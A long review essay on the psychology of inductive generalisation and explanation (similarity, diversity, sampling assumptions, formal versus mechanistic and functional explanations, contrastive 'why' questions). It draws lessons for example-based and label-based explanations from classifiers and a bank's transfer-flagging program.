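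However, models forgot the grouping once the sentences stopped appearing, and if a prompt implied a different grouping, they followed the prompt. Larger models also showed less of an advantage than smaller ones after the same amount of training. Sobotka and colleagues think this is because larger models memorise the separate facts quickly and so have less need to find the groups. This trend may not apply to the models most people use, because the largest model tested had seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and every model was trained on the same limited set of facts.

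The evidence on GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 comes from related tasks. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 for probabilities of political events that people had also judged (*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*). GPT-5 sometimes made the Linda mistake of rating a combination of two events as more probable than one of them. People sometimes rated the combination as more probable than both events, but GPT-5 never did. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 1. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), 142 people and 46 models answered questions about everyday causes. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% right and GPT-5.2 got 87%. Both did significantly better than people, but their answers matched people's less closely than those of some weaker models did.

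Neither study used Osherson's arguments, but both suggest that a more capable model may agree with people less often where people make mistakes. If this also applies to inductive arguments, such a model would rate the claim about ostriches as at least as probable as the claim about all birds, given the fact about robins. Many of its users would find this correct answer less reasonable than the wrong one.

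## How causal knowledge and beliefs about sampling change generalisation

How people generalise depends on the property and on how they think the known cases were chosen. They extend a disease to different animals than they would a fact about livers, and they may draw a narrower conclusion from the same examples if they think someone picked those examples because they had the property. The similarity-coverage model uses the same measure of similarity for every property and does not account for how the known cases were chosen.

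### Different properties, different neighbours

Heit and Rubinstein (1994), in *Similarity and Property Effects in Inductive Reasoning*, told people that one kind of animal had a property and asked how probable it was that another kind had it too. In an example from Heit's review, people thought hawks were more likely to have a liver with two chambers if chickens had one than if tigers did. But when the property was a preference for feeding at night, tigers were better evidence than chickens, apparently because tigers and hawks are both predators. A model with a fixed measure of similarity can't produce both results, because the same animal would be closer to hawks for both properties.

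Similarity could still explain this if people use one measure for anatomy and another for behaviour. Other examples are harder to explain this way. People find "poodles can bite through barbed wire" a better reason to believe that German shepherds can do it than the same fact about Dobermans, although Dobermans are much more like German shepherds. They seem to reason that if a weak dog can do it, a strong one can. Heit notes that diversity might explain this too. If people already believe that Rottweilers can bite through wire, poodles add more variety than Dobermans.

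People's generalisations also depend on how they explain the evidence. Sloman found that people consider "many ex-convicts are hired as bodyguards" good evidence that many war veterans are too, since both groups may be hired because they can fight. They consider unemployment among ex-convicts weaker evidence of unemployment among veterans, who may be out of work for different reasons. Both arguments involve the same two groups, so the groups' overall similarity can't explain the difference.

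Causal knowledge can lead people to generalise in one direction but not the other. In *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, Coley, Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment in which commercial fishermen and students learned that two sea creatures shared either a property or a disease called "theta", and then chose which other local creatures would share it. The students relied on similarity in both cases, and so did the fishermen when theta was a property. When it was a disease, the fishermen were especially likely to extend it to the infected creatures' predators, but not to their prey. A belief that animals catch diseases from their food would explain this asymmetry, which similarity does not.

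### Why these cases and not others

*A Relevance Theory of Induction* tries to explain such results with the single principle that people assume an argument's premises are there for a reason and look for that reason. If they hear that skunks have property X, they may think of stripes or a strong smell. Stripes seem relevant if the conclusion is about zebras, and the smell if it is about onions.

Douglas Medin, John Coley and colleagues, who proposed the theory, tested eight predictions on 204 students in the United States, Australia and Belgium. The students rated arguments from 1 (not very convincing) to 9 (very convincing). The table gives an example of each prediction, with the average ratings for all the arguments of that type. "Gazelles, so lions" means that gazelles have an unfamiliar property and therefore lions have it.

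| Predicted to be stronger | Predicted to be weaker | Average ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Gazelles, so lions | Lions, so gazelles | 4.69 and 4.12 |
| Bananas, so monkeys | Mice, so monkeys | 4.69 and 4.50 (not significant) |
| Sparrows and dogs, so all living things | Sparrows and seeds, so all living things | 4.10 and 3.89 |
| Grain, so mice and hawks | Grain, so mice (or so hawks) | 4.25 and 3.65 |
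| Humans, so oaks | Humans and mosquitoes, so oaks | 3.79 and 4.19 (the reverse) |
| Penguins and frogs, so giraffes | Penguins and polar bears, so giraffes | 4.70 and 4.37 |
| Chickens, so cows and pigs | Chickens, so cows (or so pigs) | 6.55 and 5.83 |
| Brown bears, so buffalo | Brown, polar and grizzly bears, so buffalo | 5.17 and 4.63 |

Six of the eight predictions held. Sparrows and seeds are a very diverse pair, but sparrows eat seeds, so students could explain the shared property without supposing that every living thing has it. Penguins and polar bears both live in the cold, which gives no reason to think that giraffes share a property with them. Students who rated arguments like the one about penguins and polar bears mentioned the shared feature in 46% of their explanations, compared with 8% for the alternatives. The results for grain and chickens show the same kind of mistake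 as the inclusion fallacy.

Most of these differences are small for a nine-point scale, and individual examples sometimes showed the opposite pattern. For example, chimpanzees and dolphins, which share a reputation for intelligence, supported a conclusion about all mammals better than chimpanzees and cows did (6.38 against 4.71), as the ordinary diversity effect would predict.

A simpler explanation for the penguin result is that people see penguins and eagles as a more diverse pair than penguins and polar bears. In one study, 72 people rated seven such pairs of arguments, always with a conclusion about all animals. They again found arguments from pairs like penguins and eagles stronger than arguments from pairs like penguins and polar bears, with average ratings of 51.8% and 44.7%. Another 45 people rated how similar the animals in each pair were, and they thought penguins were more like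 polar bears than like eagles. Over all 13 arguments, similarity and strength had a correlation of −.86, so more diverse pairs tended to make stronger arguments.

In the original study, 20 research assistants in Belgium chose the more similar of two pairs and were told to ignore "associations". They mostly chose pairs like penguins and eagles. When 68 people in England made the same kind of choice, they picked pairs like penguins and polar bears 71% of the time, or 65% if told to ignore associations. The similarity-coverage model can therefore explain this result, provided that its measure of similarity includes where animals live. The retest doesn't affect the result for sparrows and seeds, which hardly anyone considers similar. Under either explanation, if the examples someone chooses share a conspicuous feature, people will doubt that the property extends to things without it.

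### Experts who reason from ecology

Students know little about most animals, so they have little besides similarity to base their generalisations on. *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) compared students at the University of Michigan with Itza' Maya, who farm and hunt in the Guatemalan rainforest. Both groups sorted cards naming local mammals, and the researchers used each group's sorting to find similar and dissimilar pairs. They then described two diseases on an island, one found in a similar pair and the other in a dissimilar pair, and asked which disease all the other mammals would have.

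The students chose the dissimilar pair's disease 96% of the time and the Itza' 35% of the time, less often than chance. (Coley, Shafto and colleagues give the Itza' figure as 38%.) One Itza' woman chose a disease of rats and mice over a disease of tapirs and squirrels. She reasoned that rats and mice live close together and can infect each other, whereas tapirs and squirrels would probably need something like a bat to bite them both.

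The Itza' do understand the value of varied evidence. When they imagined buying several bags of corn and checking only two cobs, they preferred to see cobs from two different bags. In the disease problems, they used what they knew about how diseases spread.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because tree experts in the Chicago area also disagreed with one another. In one problem, disease A affected a pine and a willow, disease B affected two kinds of birch, and the experts said which disease would affect more other kinds of tree. Over all such problems, taxonomists chose the more diverse pair 86% of the time, landscapers 71% and park maintenance workers 27%. In the pine and birch problem, almost all the maintenance workers chose disease B, often because birches catch diseases easily and cities plant a lot of them, giving the disease more chances to spread. All three groups knew a great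 deal about trees, so the amount of knowledge can't explain the difference either. The maintenance workers generally had less formal education, but they also had different experience, since their job includes removing diseased trees.

*Expertise and category-based induction* (Proffitt, Coley and Medin, 2000) reports the tree study in full. According to Coley, Shafto and colleagues, 56% of the experts' justifications mentioned causes or ecology. One tree expert thought a disease of river birches would affect all trees because birches are so susceptible. He then said the same of a disease of gingkos, because gingkos are so resistant that only a very powerful disease could infect them. He felt he had contradicted himself, but both arguments are sensible.

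These experts weren't reasoning badly, because a disease isn't a blank property to someone who knows how diseases spread. If a program explains its diagnosis by showing a doctor similar past patients, the doctor may likewise think about what caused each patient's illness, whether or not the program used that information.

Causal reasoning takes time, however. In a study described by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, musicians and composers rated arguments about which composers use some technique. When they had at least 15 seconds to think, they didn't rate arguments that were strong by similarity and diversity significantly higher than weak ones (4.18 and 3.53 out of 7). When another group of musicians had to answer quickly, the difference was larger and significant (4.24 and 3.02), as it was for people without musical training. Experts in a hurry may generalise much as novices do, though with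 only 11 experts in each group, the sizes of these differences are uncertain.

Experts and novices also share a preference for generalising within narrow categories. Coley and colleagues found that both American students and the Itza' were much more willing to extend a property to all trout or all oaks than to all fish or all trees. This is surprising for the students, because Rosch's students knew most about living things at the level of "fish" and "tree". The American students knew little about trout but apparently expected them to share hidden properties. Similarly, someone who can't describe a magpie may still assume that what is true of one magpie is true of the rest.

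Medin and Atran conclude in *The Native Mind* that findings from the usual study participants in industrialised societies, such as the effects of typicality and diversity, often fail to hold for other people. A method of explanation that works for students may therefore work differently for its intended users.

### The size principle

Relevance theory holds that people consider why they are seeing these cases, but it doesn't give a formula for what they should conclude. Bayesian models do. In these models, a hypothesis is a set of things that might share the property, such as all monkeys or all mammals. People begin with some idea of how probable each hypothesis is and update it when they see examples:

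P(hypothesis given examples) = P(examples given hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) ÷ (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

The probability of the examples depends on how someone chose them. Suppose an island has ten species of mammal, four of them monkeys, and a new disease affects either the four monkey species or all ten species. The two hypotheses are equally probable at first. A vet then names two affected species, and both are monkeys.

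If the vet drew the names at random from a list of affected species, each monkey had a 1 in 4 chance of being drawn under the smaller hypothesis and a 1 in 10 chance under the larger one. For two draws, the probabilities are (1/4)² = 1/16 and (1/10)² = 1/100, assuming the vet could have drawn the same species twice. The examples therefore favour the smaller set by 6.25 to 1. This effect, called the size principle, arises because the larger set could easily have produced other examples.

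The vet could instead have picked two species at random from all ten, tested them and found that both had the disease. The chance of picking those two would be the same under both hypotheses, and both predict positive tests, so the ratio would be 1 and the examples would give no reason to prefer the smaller set. Psychologists call the first procedure strong sampling and the second weak sampling.

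If the examples are a monkey and a seal, only the larger set contains both, so the procedure no longer matters. The table shows the resulting probability that all ten species have the disease.

| Examples | Drawn from affected species | Drawn from all species |
|---|---|---|
| Two monkeys | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| A monkey and a seal | 1 | 1 |

Diverse examples support the general conclusion better in both columns, but their advantage is larger in the first. This is because the two monkeys are evidence against a wide spread only if the vet could have named other affected animals.

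The size principle also explains how extra examples can weaken an argument. If the examples are drawn from the affected species, the probability that all ten species have the disease falls from 0.29 after one monkey to 0.14 after two and 0.06 after three. Students may have reasoned this way when they judged three kinds of bear to be weaker evidence about buffalo than one. The similarity-coverage model can't predict that result when the extra animals are also mammals.

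Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, tested this prediction in an experiment with 24 people, who imagined they were training as vets. After seeing three chimps with a disease, people thought horses were less likely to catch it than after seeing only one. The effect was small, but it appeared for all five animals tested. The similarity-coverage model predicts no difference, because a second chimp is no more like a horse than the first.

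Sanjana and Tenenbaum's model also fitted two of Osherson's datasets slightly better than the similarity-coverage model did. But it still depends on similarity, because they built its hypotheses by grouping animals that people had judged to be alike. When they used the animals' real evolutionary tree instead, the predictions were much worse. Groups based on similarity also wouldn't include "everything that eats infected fish", so a modeller would have to add that hypothesis to explain how the fishermen generalised. *A Relevance Theory of Induction* similarly objects that an earlier Bayesian model doesn't predict what knowledge people bring to mind, although that knowledge provides most of the explanation. Sanjana and Tenenbaum's more distinctive contribution is their account of sampling.

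### Telling people how the examples were chosen

*The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* (Hayes, Navarro and colleagues, 2019) tested that account on 184 people. Everyone saw the same six arguments, three with diverse premises (such as dogs, rats and whales) and three with similar ones (such as rabbits, raccoons and squirrels). The researchers matched the two sets of premises for typicality. One group read that someone had chosen the examples to illustrate the variety of things with the property. The other read that the examples came from a student opening a book on plants and animals at random pages. People then rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that all members of a category, such as mammals, had the property.

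Diverse premises received higher ratings than similar ones overall (5.08 against 4.48), but the difference was smaller for people who thought the examples were random. The results were 36 times more probable if the size of the diversity effect depended on sampling than if it didn't. People who thought the examples were random also gave higher ratings overall (5.23 against 4.33), as the Bayesian model predicts. They still showed some diversity effect, and about 30% of people in the other group showed little or none.

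The first group was told that the examples would illustrate variety, which goes further than strong sampling. If examples are meant to show variety, three small furry animals strongly suggest that only such animals have the property. The groups also saw different filler questions, meant to make the instructions more believable, so the instructions alone might have had less effect.

A separate series of experiments avoids the first problem. In one, reported in *Selective sampling and inductive inference* (Hayes, Banner and colleagues, 2019), 225 people were asked to imagine a robot collecting rocks on another planet. Everyone saw the same small rocks, all of which contained a valuable substance called plaxium. Half the people were told that the robot's claw could hold only small rocks, and the rest that its camera had picked out the first rocks to test positive for plaxium.

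With the camera, the absence of large rocks suggests that they don't contain plaxium, but with the small claw, it isn't evidence about where plaxium occurs. The groups did not clearly differ after two rocks, but after six and after twelve, the camera group was more doubtful that large rocks contained plaxium. A few small rocks in a row could be due to chance, but chance is a less plausible explanation for twelve.

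People may not make every adjustment the model implies they should. If large rocks are rare, their absence from the camera's sample is weaker evidence, so the two groups should differ less. In an experiment with 789 people, Hayes, Banner and colleagues found no clear sign of this smaller difference. However, they concluded overall, drawing also on a fourth experiment, that such base rates matter.

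### Choosing examples to explain a program

When a program explains its output with examples, the user may not know how it chose them. Suppose a classifier shows three photographs that it labelled "magpie", all taken on lawns. Half of the magpie photographs in the collection show lawns, and the user wonders whether the classifier recognises magpies anywhere or only on lawns. If it picked the three at random from everything it labelled "magpie", they favour the lawn hypothesis by 8 to 1, because a classifier that recognises magpies anywhere would produce three lawns only one time in eight. If it picked the photographs most similar to the user's own, which also shows a lawn, they are nearly useless for deciding between the two hypotheses. A user who misunderstands how the examples were chosen can therefore reach the wrong conclusion even if all three are genuine.

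Users can also make the opposite error. If a designer shows only cases that the program got right, a user who takes them for a random sample will overestimate the program's accuracy. Designers should therefore say how they chose the examples, for instance "these are the three training photographs most similar to yours". A caption may not be enough, though. People in the rock experiments had to pass a short test on how the robot collected its rocks before they saw any, and few app users would accept such a test.

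None of these experiments used explanations from an AI system, so they support this only as a prediction about example-based explanations. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues studied only living things. They leave open whether their result holds for artefacts or social categories, and think it probably doesn't hold for experts in the subject. To test the prediction directly, researchers could show two groups the same examples from a classifier, tell each group that the examples were selected in a different way, and ask both to predict what the classifier will do with new photographs.

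## Explaining by kind, by mechanism and by purpose

Knowing how a disease spreads changes people's judgements about what else is likely to have it, and an explanation can give them that knowledge. There are at least three ways to explain why a dog has four legs. A formal explanation names the kind of thing it is ("because it is a dog"). A mechanistic explanation describes what produces the feature, such as the genes that control how a puppy develops. A functional explanation describes what the feature is for, such as running. All three can be true at once, but people don't rate them equally, and the one they hear affects what they expect of other animals.

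Adults rate formal explanations as natural for many features, and both adults and young children often give them unprompted. This is puzzling because the formal explanation looks circular. The child can already see that the animal is a dog, and the answer mentions neither a cause nor a purpose.

### Principled and statistical connections

Prasada and Dillingham (2006) distinguished two ways in which a feature can be connected to a kind. *The development of principled connections and kind representations* (Haward, Wagner and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with barking and collars. People think that a dog barks because of what it is, so barking has a principled connection to dogs. Many dogs also wear collars, but people don't think this is part of being a dog, so collars have only a statistical connection. On this account, "because it is a dog" explains why a dog barks but not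 why it wears a collar.

Horne and Khemlani (2018), in *Conceptual constraints on generating explanations*, list sentences that separate the two kinds of connection:

| Sentence | "four wheels" | "a radio" |
|---|---|---|
| Cars have … | fine | fine |
| Most cars have … | fine | fine |
| Cars are supposed to have … | fine | odd |
| That has … because it is a car | fine | odd |
| One aspect of being a car is having … | fine | odd |
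| All normal cars have … | fine | odd |

How common a feature is doesn't determine whether it has a principled connection to the kind. "Ducks lay eggs" expresses a principled connection, although drakes and ducklings don't lay eggs. Barns are typically red, but that connection isn't principled, since a green barn isn't defective.

Haward and colleagues tested whether 76 children aged four to seven and 36 adults saw a missing feature as a defect. Some participants saw things with principled features, such as a cow with four legs, and then a similar thing without the feature, such as a cow with three. Others saw statistical features, such as a round plate followed by a square one. Participants judged that something was wrong with the second thing 68% of the time when it lacked a principled feature and 8% of the time when it lacked a statistical one. Even the youngest children distinguished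 the two kinds of feature as sharply as adults did.

The principled features were also more common, according to estimates from another 45 adults (91% against 70%). But among three features of each type with similar estimates, the earlier gap was almost the same, at 67% against 9%.

Their second experiment, with 115 children and 40 adults, was about explanations, and its results were much less clear. Participants saw two things of the same kind and answered questions such as "Why are both of these sharp?" for knives or "Why are both of these round?" for plates. The table shows how often they gave a formal explanation.

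| | Principled feature | Statistical feature |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 54% | 39% |
| Adults | 81% | 61% |

They didn't answer every question this way. When asked why two watches had sand in them, they typically replied that the wind had blown the watches into the sand. But adults said "because they are plates", or something like it, for 61% of the statistical features, which they shouldn't have done if this kind of answer explains only principled features.

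Haward and colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that a formal explanation can also identify which kind matters. A school bus is also a bus and a vehicle, but of these kinds only school buses are usually yellow. The questions referred to the objects as "these" without naming them, so participants may have thought the questioner needed to know the kind. This suggestion is sensible, but the experiment didn't test it. There is therefore strong evidence that people distinguish the two connections, but weaker evidence that they reserve formal explanations for one of them.

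### Does the answer only point to a cause?

Other psychologists think that a formal explanation explains nothing by itself. Gelman, Cimpian and Roberts proposed in 2018 that it stands in for an unknown cause inside the thing. On their account, "because it is a dog" means that something about dogs, which the speaker can't specify, gives them four legs. Hemmatian and Sloman, also in 2018, proposed that a formal explanation directs people to knowledge that others in their community have.

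*Are formal explanations mere placeholders or pointers?* (Rivera, Prasad and Prasada, 2023) reports four experiments on this dispute, which compared formal explanations with obvious tautologies and with answers that clearly only stand in for some inner cause. People didn't treat the formal explanations as tautologies. Formal explanations also suited only certain features and worked across different subject areas, whereas the stand-ins did not show this pattern. Rivera and colleagues conclude that formal explanations do explain, and that pointing to further causes is an additional function. An example from geometry supports their view, because "it has three sides because it is a triangle" can hardly refer to a hidden mechanism.

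Aslanov and Guerra (2023), in *Tautological formal explanations*, chose labels that really are circular. "Alcohol promotes cancer because it is a carcinogen" adds nothing, since a carcinogen is something that promotes cancer. They asked students in Chile and Russia to rate 24 explanations, some of this type, some that openly repeated the claim ("because it is a substance that promotes cancer") and some that gave a real reason ("because its metabolic products damage cell DNA"). Each sample had 48 students after exclusions. Their estimated average ratings, from 1 to 7, were:

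| Explanation | Chile | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Open repetition | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Category label | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| Real reason | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Replacing a definition with the word it defines raised an explanation's rating by about one point in Chile and nearly two in Russia. Students who picked the right definition of the label in a later test didn't rate these explanations significantly differently from those who picked a wrong one. Aslanov and Guerra take this as evidence against Prasada's theory, which assumes that people know what the category involves.

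That conclusion is too strong. Their own simulations showed only about a 10% chance of detecting a knowledge effect as small as the one they observed. Someone could also fail the test and still know the relevant part. For example, a student who thinks that a polyglot is a trained linguist may well believe that polyglots speak many languages.

The two sets of results are compatible. Calling something a "dog" implies much more than that it has four legs, so it can relate that feature to others, while calling something a "carcinogen" implies only the feature being explained. Aslanov and Guerra suggest that people are used to useful answers of the form "because it is an X" and give some credit to empty answers of the same form.

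Horne and Khemlani found that people also accept very vague explanations. Their participants read, for example, that chemists in Denver had tried to store nitride in lithium atoms with unexpectedly poor results. In the first study, 50 people chose among four explanations, and they picked "Something about the nature of lithium nitride" about four times as often as any other, including one about high altitudes. In the second study, 102 people chose a shorter version, "Something about lithium nitride", nearly three times as often as "Something about what most lithium nitride is like". But the shorter statement is true whenever the longer one is, so people who wanted the most plausible option were right to choose it. The result is better evidence that people look for causes inside a thing before considering its surroundings than that they prefer vague explanations.

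### What the listener expects to do next

If explanations help people to make inferences, the best type should depend on which inferences they need. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo tested this in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations* (2017), using 412 people and 16 invented organisms and devices. One organism, the glenta, has light-seeking receptors that make it rise during the day to the ocean's surface, where it replenishes its oxygen. Everyone read all of these facts, then rated one explanation of why a glenta rises, from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The explanation was formal ("because it's a glenta, and glentas rise"), mechanistic (the receptors), functional (the oxygen) or circular ("because some things can rise").

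Three groups knew that after each rating they would have to predict whether a hidden organism or device had the same feature. The first group would learn only whether it was the same kind, the second only whether it had the same mechanism, and the third only whether it had the same function or need. A fourth group made no predictions.

| Expected to predict from | Formal | Mechanistic | Functional | Circular |
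|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 4.03 | 7.46 | 7.27 | 2.04 |
| Mechanism | 3.64 | 7.44 | 6.57 | 1.85 |
| Function | 3.52 | 6.64 | 7.49 | 1.97 |
| No prediction | 3.04 | 6.76 | 7.22 | 1.63 |

People who expected to use a type of information rated the matching explanations higher than the other two predicting groups did, by about half a point on average, and all three differences were significant. However, people who expected to predict from kinds still rated formal explanations more than three points below mechanistic and functional ones, and they rated mechanistic explanations as highly as the people who expected to use mechanisms did. Expected use therefore shifts people's preferences a little without reversing them.

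Formal explanations may have received low ratings partly because the kinds were invented. People can't know whether rising to the surface is part of being a glenta or just common among glentas, so they can't tell whether being a glenta explains it.

It is also unclear whether a suitable task makes an explanation seem better or an unsuitable one makes it seem worse. The supplement to *Contextual Utility Affects Explanation Evaluation* reports signs of both in the first experiment. In the second, the only significant difference from the group without predictions was that people who expected to use functions rated mechanistic explanations lower, at 6.19 instead of 6.95. The supplement also gives the same sentence as both the formal and the circular explanation for three of the eight devices. If participants saw that wording, the real gap between these two types is larger than the table shows.

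At the end of the second experiment, people judged how likely some new explanations were to be true. Their earlier task had no detectable effect on these judgements. Lipton thought that people use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to its likeliness. If so, the task might have affected both. But the task's effect could have worn off by then, so this is only weak evidence against Lipton.

In *Explanation Is Effective Because It Is Selective*, Lombrozo and Liquin (2023) review research indicating that people are more satisfied by explanations that seem to support useful learning. They add that these impressions are imperfect.

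### How explaining changes what people generalise

How people explain a feature also affects how they categorise things. In *Explanation and categorization*, Lombrozo (2009) told 192 students about invented categories such as the holing, a flower with certain compounds in its stem that usually make it bend over. Everyone explained why holings bend, and half were also asked what purpose bending might serve. They then chose which of two flowers was more likely to be a holing, one that had the compounds but didn't bend or one that bent but didn't have the compounds. Across all the categories, 71% of those asked only why chose the item with the cause, compared with 55% of those also asked about a purpose. Both groups had read the same facts, so the difference came from how they explained them.

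Hearing an explanation can have a similar effect. In *When and how children use explanations to guide generalizations*, Vasil, Ruggeri and Lombrozo (2022) told 108 children aged four to seven about objects such as daxes, which have special tape that makes them sticky so that they can pick up marbles. A puppet said that the object was sticky because it had special tape, because it needed to pick up marbles, or because it was a dax. The children then learned one fact about a hidden object and guessed whether it was sticky too.

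Children were more confident when the fact matched the explanation they had heard. Among six- and seven-year-olds, the average confidence rating out of 4 was 3.72 when a shared mechanism matched the explanation and 3.15 when it didn't. For a shared purpose, the ratings were 3.72 and 3.22. For a shared kind, they were 3.44 and 3.53, so an explanation by kind ("because it's a dax") made no detectable difference. Younger children showed little effect of any explanation, though the difference between the age groups was not significant.

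Williams and Lombrozo (2010), in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, studied people who had to find a pattern themselves. Participants saw eight alien robots, four called glorps and four called drents. Three of the glorps had square bodies and three of the drents had round ones, so body shape gave the right answer for six of the eight (the 75% rule). Each robot's feet had a different shape, but all the glorps' feet were pointed and all the drents' were flat, which gave a less obvious 100% rule. Some participants explained why robots belonged to their category, while others did a different task with them. The table shows how many later gave the 100% rule as the difference between the categories.

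| Comparison task | People who explained | People who did the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Describing each robot | 26 of 75 | 6 of 75 |
| Thinking aloud | 48 of 120 | 16 of 120 |
| Studying freely | 17 of 60 | 8 of 60 |

Paying attention to the feet wasn't enough to find the 100% rule. People who described the robots mentioned feet more often than those who explained, but they usually named particular shapes, such as triangles, without noticing what the shapes had in common. They remembered most of the robots better than the explainers did. In all three experiments, most explainers missed the rule too.

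Williams and Lombrozo argue that explaining a case means showing that it fits a general pattern, so people who try to explain look for patterns that cover as many cases as possible. They predict that this will do harm when there is no real pattern, or when people have seen too few cases.

A calculation shows how easily this could happen. Suppose each of the eight robots has 20 features that are either present or absent at random. Any one feature has a 2 in 256 chance of perfectly separating the glorps from the drents. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (127/128)²⁰, or about 15%. Someone determined to explain the categories could find such a feature and rely on it for the next robot, where it would be useless.

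Follow-up experiments by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder found such harm when patterns had exceptions. Prompting people to explain made them apply the pattern to cases it didn't fit.

Labels also affect which patterns people find. In *Explanation and prior knowledge interact to guide learning*, Williams and Lombrozo (2013) gave the robots either nonsense names or meaningful ones, such as "indoor robots" and "outdoor robots". The meaningful names gave people a reason to look at the feet, since pointed or flat feet might suit different surfaces. People were most likely to find this kind of pattern when they saw meaningful names and were also prompted to explain. But explaining did not help them find more patterns overall, so a label can direct attention to one pattern at the expense of others.

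### "Flagged because it is a high-risk account"

Suppose a bank's program stops a transfer, and the customer reads the explanation "flagged because it is a high-risk account". What the customer learns from this depends on how the bank decides which accounts are high-risk.

The program might flag accounts that score above 0.8 and use "high-risk" to mean just that. Saying that an account was flagged because it is high-risk is then like saying "because it is a carcinogen". Every flagged account is high-risk by definition, so a customer who knows about the flag learns nothing new.

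But the bank might have already classified its accounts on other grounds, for example by treating every account less than 30 days old as high-risk. Suppose it flags some transfers because the account is high-risk and others because the recipient is suspicious. A customer who is told that the account is high-risk can then rule out the recipient as the reason, and can expect the next large transfer to be flagged too, whoever receives it. The explanation identifies which of several kinds matters, which is the function Haward and colleagues describe. It works only if the customer knows what the bank means by "high-risk". "Because the account is less than 30 days old" is better, since it also lets the customer work out when the flags will stop.

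Different readers need different information. An analyst who wants to know which other accounts the program will flag can use the kind. A customer who wants to avoid another flag needs to know the mechanism, such as three transfers to new recipients within an hour. A manager deciding whether to keep the rule needs to know its purpose, perhaps to give victims of fraud time to report it. The results with glentas suggest that all three, even the analyst, would prefer the mechanism or the purpose to the label. The results with carcinogens suggest that people would give the label a middling rating even when it gives no information, so satisfaction surveys might not reveal that it is uninformative.

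A label can also mislead staff. Horne and Khemlani's participants preferred causes inside a thing to causes in its surroundings, so bank staff may take "high-risk" to describe something lasting about the account or its owner, when the program responded only to the account's age. Staff who try to explain a handful of flags may settle on a pattern that the program doesn't use. These predictions come from experiments that didn't involve AI systems, but a bank could easily test them by showing staff either the label or the actual condition and asking which new accounts the program will flag.

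## Why people ask for contrasts and pick out one cause

Suppose a bank stops a customer's transfer. The customer may wonder why it stopped this transfer when last week's went through, or why it stopped theirs when a neighbour's went through. The bank might answer the first question by saying that the recipient is new, and the second by saying that the customer's account is new. Both facts may have contributed to the decision, so the better answer depends on which comparison the customer has in mind.

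Miller's claim that explanations are contrastive comes from philosophers who held that "why P?" means "why P rather than Q?", where Q is the foil. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, retells Alan Garfinkel's example of the bank robber Willy Sutton. When a priest asked Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton answered that banks were where the money was. His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other businesses, but the priest wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than living honestly.

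Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that people explain everyday events by comparing what happened with a foil, a case in which it didn't happen. They treat whatever the two cases share as background and call what differs "the" cause. In Hilton's example, if the question is why the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Japan in 1945 rather than defeating it by conventional means, the answer refers to the lives that an invasion would have cost. If the question is why it bombed Japan in 1945 but not North Korea in 1951, the answer is that in 1945 it had no nuclear retaliation to fear. The war with Japan was also necessary for the decision, but it doesn't answer the first question, because the two countries would have been at war either way.

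### The Difference Condition

Peter Lipton tried to state exactly what an answer to a contrastive question must contain. Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, discusses Lipton's rule, which is known as the Difference Condition:

An explanation of why P happened rather than Q must name a causal difference between the two cases: something that helped to cause P and had no counterpart among the events that led up to Q not happening.

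Suppose Smith developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones did not. If only Smith had syphilis, his syphilis explains why he rather than Jones developed paresis. If both had syphilis, it does not explain the contrast, although it still caused Smith's paresis.

Lipton's *Making a Difference* also gives the example of a race at high altitude. If Johnson runs especially well at altitude and Christie doesn't, the altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won. It doesn't explain why Johnson rather than Williams won if Williams is a high-altitude specialist too. The example shows how a new foil can call for a new answer, but it fits the Difference Condition awkwardly, because Christie ran at the same altitude. Strictly, the difference is Johnson's talent for running there. Lipton uses the example to give credit to a rival account by David Lewis, in which the explanation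 must be a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q if Q had happened.

Lipton rejects Lewis's account because it accepts too many explanations. Lewis had said that he visited Monash University rather than Oxford because Monash invited him. Suppose Oxford had invited him as well. The Monash invitation still wouldn't have caused a trip to Oxford, so it would pass Lewis's test, but it wouldn't explain why he chose Monash. It would fail the Difference Condition because Oxford had sent a corresponding invitation.

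The Difference Condition has its own counterexamples. Sober points out that if a coin is heavily biased towards heads, the bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails. The same cause explains why heads came up and why tails didn't, and nothing is missing from the history of tails not coming up. Sober proposes instead that an explanation must correctly describe what caused P and what prevented Q, and must make P more probable than Q. Suppose someone draws a green ball from an urn that holds one green ball for every four red ones. The urn's contents explain why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red. Sober's rule also fits the race, since the altitude was the same for everyone but favoured Johnson over Christie.

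### Contrastive and counterfactual questions

A contrastive question is about what caused the difference between an outcome and its foil, while a counterfactual question is about what would have happened if something had been different. "If Johnson had never trained, he wouldn't have won" is a true counterfactual, but if Christie trained just as hard, it doesn't explain why Johnson won rather than Christie.

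A difference between the two cases explains the contrast only if the outcome depended on it. In *Different Senses of "Contrastive Explanation"* (2022), a philosopher explains that a friend bought a house and the philosopher did not because the friend has a "real job" and therefore money. This works only if the friend would not have bought the house as a philosopher. The friend also has black shoes and the philosopher red ones, but that explains nothing, because the friend would have bought the house even in red shoes. A good answer to a contrastive question therefore needs a true counterfactual and must concern something that distinguishes the outcome from the foil. An AI system that gives contrasts has to find out both what the user's foil is and what would change its own output.

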